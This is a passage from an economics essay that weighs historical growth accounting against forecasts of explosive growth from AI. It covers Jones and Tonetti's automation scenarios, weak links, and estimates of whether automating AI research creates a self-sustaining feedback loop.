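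That leaves 1 percentage point for new ideas, which Jones splits between population and the share of people in research by assuming that λ/(1 − φ) is one-third. The workforce grew by about 1 percent a year, so population accounts for a third of a point and the rising research share for the rest. If the ratio were one-half, each would account for half a point. Fernald and Charles Jones had earlier calculated, in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), that research effort had grown by 4.2 percent a year and that the ratio was 0.38. These figures all depend on official research statistics, which miss, for example, much of the work of starting new businesses.

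The accounting also suggests that growth has been steady partly by luck. Schooling, employment, discrimination and research changed for different reasons, and the model doesn't explain why their effects keep adding up to 2 percent.

If everything but population growth stopped contributing, income per person would grow by only 0.3 percent a year. The other sources of growth will not all run out together, but rising schooling is already close to doing so. Americans born in the 1970s spent almost 14 years in education, twice as long as those born in the 1880s, but more recent generations seem to have spent slightly less.

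The share of people doing research has far more room to grow. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers by official counts, or one or two in every thousand people. If this share grew 2 percent a year, it would take more than 200 years to reach one in ten. Jones expects many of the new researchers to come from China, India and other developing countries. If the number of researchers tripled, income per person would eventually be 44 percent higher. Women are another large source of potential researchers, since they still made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016.

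But research employment has been growing more slowly. In the United States it grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent from then until 2018. If technology grows one-third as fast as research employment, those rates would sustain technological growth of 1.1 and 0.7 percent a year. Across all the rich countries plus China and Russia, growth in research employment barely slowed, from an annual 3.2 percent in the years after 1991 to 3.0 percent later. It is unclear how much this helps sustain technological growth, because some Chinese research goes into catching up with what others already know.

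Population growth, the only source of growth without a ceiling in Jones's model, may end this century if current projections are right. Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year when research effort begins to shrink by 1 percent a year. With λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 3, technology would improve by only another 59 percent in total. Even with φ at 1, as in Romer's model, it would never triple. A shrinking population can still increase its research effort for a long time by putting a larger share of its people into research. If that share grew by 2 percent a year while the population fell by 1 percent, research effort would grow by about 1 percent a year, which would sustain technological growth of a third of a percent a year under the first set of parameters.

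## How well does this history support forecasts of faster progress from AI?

Many forecasts of explosive growth from AI start from the history of population. Under Malthusian conditions, higher output supported more people, and more people found more ideas. Falling birth rates broke that loop. AI systems that can do research could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more AI researchers on them. The history makes this argument plausible, but it is little help with timing, which depends mostly on how soon AI can do the tasks that still need people.

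### Buying more researchers

In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a machine that instantly copies people. He thinks the economy, which has doubled every few decades over the past century, could then double every year or even every month until it ran into other limits. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, from the same series, extends the argument to people who exist as software, which is easy to copy exactly.

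Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that for most of the past 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology all increased when output rose, and growth sped up. The demographic transition ended the link between output and labour, which could explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI could bring back the increasing returns that drove the earlier acceleration. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in less than three years.

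The argument depends on whether computers can do research in place of people. If only people can do it, an economy that doubles its income while its population stays the same also roughly doubles its researchers' pay, so spending 3 percent of income on research still employs about the same number of them. If computers can do the research, and their price doesn't rise with wages, 3 percent of the doubled income buys twice as much research.

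Population figures from before 1500 are poor, which weakens any forecast that extends a curve fitted to them. This matters less for the forecasters' argument about AI, which requires the mechanism to work from now on, whether or not it has produced a smooth curve since the Stone Age.

### What carries over from the past

The number of AI copies that can do research depends on chips, electricity and money, not on births, schooling or free time. The evidence that potatoes enlarged populations, or that factories drew teenagers out of school, is therefore almost no help in predicting how fast that number can grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, whereas world population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year.

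It is less clear how much of this growth AI has caused. Investors fund most of the AI companies' spending because they expect later profits, so the growth in AI researchers still depends partly on those expectations rather than on what AI has already produced.

Of the historical inputs, AI still needs only recorded knowledge, which it learns from. Every human chemist has to spend years learning chemistry, but a company can train a model once and run many copies. AI could therefore avoid much of the burden of knowledge that has lengthened scientists' training.

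Evidence on the second link, from research effort to invention, is more relevant. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they have all learned the same things. That duplication would lower λ. Whether past estimates of φ apply depends on why ideas have become harder to find. AI will face the same problem if people have already made the easy discoveries, but it may not if the main cause is that each generation has more to learn.

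Historical estimates also treat skill and numbers as interchangeable. Economists usually calculate research effort by multiplying the number of researchers by their skill, which implies that enough beginners can replace any expert. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper reasonably considers this implausible. A million copies of an AI that is a mediocre researcher might therefore add much less than this calculation suggests, while an AI that surpassed the best human researchers could add more than any increase in numbers.

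Extra researchers also add little if there are no posts for them, as with the Soviet mathematicians in the United States. AI researchers could face a similar shortage of computing power to run their experiments, or of laboratories to test their ideas about drugs and materials.

### How strong must the loop be?

Growth accelerates if φ + λη is above 1, where η is the response of research effort to technology. Suppose AI does all research and receives a fixed share of output, while people still do some of the other work. A 1 percent advance in technology raises output by 1 percent at first. The richer economy then builds more machines, which raise output further. If machines and other capital earn a share m of all income, the eventual rise in output, and so in research effort, is

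η = 1 / (1 − m)

If m is one-third, η is 1.5. If m is two-thirds, η is 3. The table shows how large m has to be before growth accelerates:

| λ | φ | η must be above | Capital's share of income must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Any share is enough |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Zero |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | One-half |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | Two-thirds |
| 0.5 | −2 | 6 | Five-sixths |

The first row uses the value of φ for computer chips, and the fourth is close to the estimate for the American economy as a whole. Capital earned 42 percent of income in American private business in 2023. At that share η is about 1.7, so with λ at 1, growth would accelerate only if φ were above −0.7. Automating research alone would therefore not accelerate growth under the economy-wide estimate, but it would if ideas in general were as easy to build on as ideas about chips.

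When machines can do all work, m reaches 1 and η has no upper limit. The economy can then grow just by building more machines, and each improvement to the machines makes it grow faster, even if φ is far below zero.

Capital's share of income can stay flat while machines take over one task after another, because each task becomes cheap once a machine does it well. The share may therefore fail to rise as explosive growth approaches, although this calculation might suggest that it would.

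### Weak links

Suppose a medical researcher spends half her time on calculations and half interviewing patients. A computer that does all the calculations instantly lets her finish at most twice as many studies. Interviewing is then a weak link, a slowly improving task that limits total output because other tasks can't replace it. The threshing machine had several weak links, since it needed good metal and passable roads as well as an inventor.

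Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that AI may well accelerate growth, but that weak links, the tasks machines still can't do, will delay most of the gain until machines can do nearly everything. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Information technology's share of American output has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s, because prices fell about as fast as use grew.

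Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another. If σ is zero, it can't do so at all. If σ is 1 or more, infinite output of one task makes total output infinite. The gains depend heavily on σ:

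| σ | Infinitely good software (2 percent of output) | Infinitely good cognitive work (one-third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 percent | 14 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 6 percent | 238 percent |

These gains are one-time and exclude any new ideas the machines might find. But they show why an AI system can be extraordinary at programming and still barely affect national income.

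### Measuring past automation

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti divide production into a fixed set of necessary tasks, such as tilling the soil. Either people or machines do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

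No statistical agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 necessary tasks for each industry and judge how far each had been automated in different years. They call this step "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

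Jones and Tonetti combine this with official data on output, labour and capital, and estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had improved just as quickly but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have occurred.

Both figures depend on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. It is believable that growth comes from moving work to fast-improving machines, but the forecasts depend on the exact rates, which are very uncertain.

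### Jones and Tonetti's scenarios

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ at 1 and φ at −2. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their productivity grew 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's.

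The results changed as the work developed. Jones and Tonetti's January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), had only the first scenario. They added the second by March, and Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) give newer results for both:

| Version | AI continues the past: income in 2060, compared with steady growth | Machines improve as in computing: growth in 2040 |
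|---|---|---|
| January | 19 percent higher | No estimate |
| March | 13 percent higher | 9.6 percent a year |
| May | 15 percent higher | 13 percent a year |

In the first scenario, AI makes little difference for decades. In the March version, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. In the second scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some necessary task always requires a person. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth becomes so fast that the model no longer applies.

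Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people themselves improve, about 0.5 percent a year, but if machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. When AI continues past patterns, these futures look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from the next few decades of growth which one we were heading for.

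Whether the first scenario ends in an explosion at all depends on small differences. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the whole loop by a number Φ (capital phi), and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is approximately

Φ = (growth in people's productivity at their tasks + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth in total output

With σ at 0.3, as in the March version, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 0.98. With σ at 0.5, as in January, it is 1.3. The more exact values are 0.95 and 1.40, so lowering σ, one uncertain parameter, changed the forecast from an explosion to no explosion. Even with σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.75 percent instead of 1.7 would raise the approximate value to 1. Nobody can measure past automation that precisely, and asking a chatbot is an especially unreliable way to try.

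The slow timing is more robust. The January slides put infinite income about 178 years away, even with Φ at 1.40. Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, described possibly explosive growth after a 75-year delay. The model produces an explosion within a few decades only if machines take over tasks much faster than they have in the economy as a whole.

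### Do these scenarios assume slow automation?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to the early results and objects mainly to how the model works. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey adds that AI may change λ and φ themselves by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

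The objection about targeted research is weaker than it looks, because firms had the same reasons to remove costly bottlenecks in 1960 and the measured automation rate already includes the results. The objection would matter more if AI made bottlenecks easier to remove than before. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. But machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task, so digital workers would change the forecast mainly by taking over tasks sooner or multiplying faster than ordinary machines.

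Coey's point about AI that improves AI is stronger, because averages over the whole economy since 1950 might not show a fast feedback loop inside one industry until that industry began to affect all the others.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring an old house or calming a patient with dementia at night. If a general-purpose robot could learn such jobs by about 2030, the past automation rate would be a poor guide, because earlier machines needed a separate design for each task. Growth could then exceed even the 13 percent in the fast scenario for 2040. The low value of σ would matter much less, because few human tasks would be left to hold output back.

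Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for caution. They did well in a desert race in 2005, and more than 20 years later most drivers are still human. But for most of that time AI systems were much less general than they are now, so the example is better evidence that deployment takes time than that robots will learn slowly.

### AI that improves AI

A fast feedback loop is most likely in AI research, because the systems it produces can do research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems that enlarge the research workforce and then help build better systems, which enlarge it again. According to the paper, this kind of loop is not new, since better computer chips have long helped engineers design the next ones, and a shortage of computing power or data could slow it in AI.

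Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop would have to be to speed up progress with a fixed number of people and computers. They multiply three numbers: how much algorithms improve for each percent of extra research effort, how much AI's capabilities rise as algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises as capabilities rise. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1.

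The first number, λ/(1 − φ), is estimated at about 1 for AI software, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both seem to have tripled every year. That is three times the usual figure for the American economy. The measure of capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

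Engineers at Anthropic reported that by April 2026 Claude made them about four times as productive. Over roughly the same period, from early 2025, the company's models gained 16 points, so productivity rose about 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure too high and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also think it is getting stronger, since newer models have helped researchers far more than older ones did.

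This conclusion is fragile, because current data can't place the loop firmly on either side of the threshold. One estimate they cite has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the first number rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, which is below their estimate of 9. But effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months.

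Other researchers expect a stronger loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes several kinds of research that help one another and the extra research that higher output can pay for. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50 percent that better software alone would sustain an acceleration, 65 percent for better chip designs alone and 80 percent for making more chips alone.

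Six years is much sooner than Jones and Tonetti's dates, but Davidson and colleagues' simulation assumes that AI has already taken over all software research, while Jones and Tonetti try to predict how long automation takes. Jones and Tonetti also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

The software loop could also stall for lack of computers. Some improvements in algorithms help only when companies train larger models, so AI researchers would have to wait for new chips to benefit from their own ideas. Local opposition to data centres could make them wait longer. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

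### Evidence from 2026

AI has begun to do some of the work that people expected to remain a weak link. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) compared human researchers' decisions in AI research with those of Claude models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Deciding what to try next is harder to automate than programming, so this gain matters more for the loop than another rise in coding speed, though Anthropic was testing its own models.

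AI models' abilities were still uneven in the first half of 2026. On optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often failed at complex debugging. Trehan and Chopra (2026) studied four attempts to have AI do research on its own and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Such results can go out of date within months.

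Coding seems to have sped up more than the work it supports. Favaro and Clark report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the company's engineers estimated that their own productivity rose about fourfold. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These figures come from different groups, people may misjudge their own productivity, and adding more lines does not always make code better. Still, weak links would produce gaps like these, because faster coding doesn't remove the need for someone to decide what to build and check that it works.

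AI can also do a large share of research without greatly speeding it up. If AI does a quarter of a company's research and the staff do as much as before, total research effort rises by a third. With λ at 0.5, the flow of new ideas then rises by 15 percent. That gain would be valuable, but far smaller than the multiplication of researchers described in forecasts of explosive progress.

Some of the gains may be temporary. AI agents working alone on an algorithm may find the easy improvements quickly and then make little further progress. Cunningham and colleagues say this pattern has been widely observed, though only informally. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. A burst of progress after companies apply AI to such problems would therefore not show that progress had permanently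 accelerated.

Forecasts differ widely too. In August 2025 METR asked forecasters about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that it would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because an AI system could build its successor without progress becoming three times as fast, for instance if computing power were scarce.

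Even if AI research speeds up, the rest of the economy may not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish progress in narrow skills, such as improving algorithms, from progress in the broader skills that most of the economy needs. Progress in narrow skills could accelerate on its own, since AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as it can for many mathematical proofs. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.
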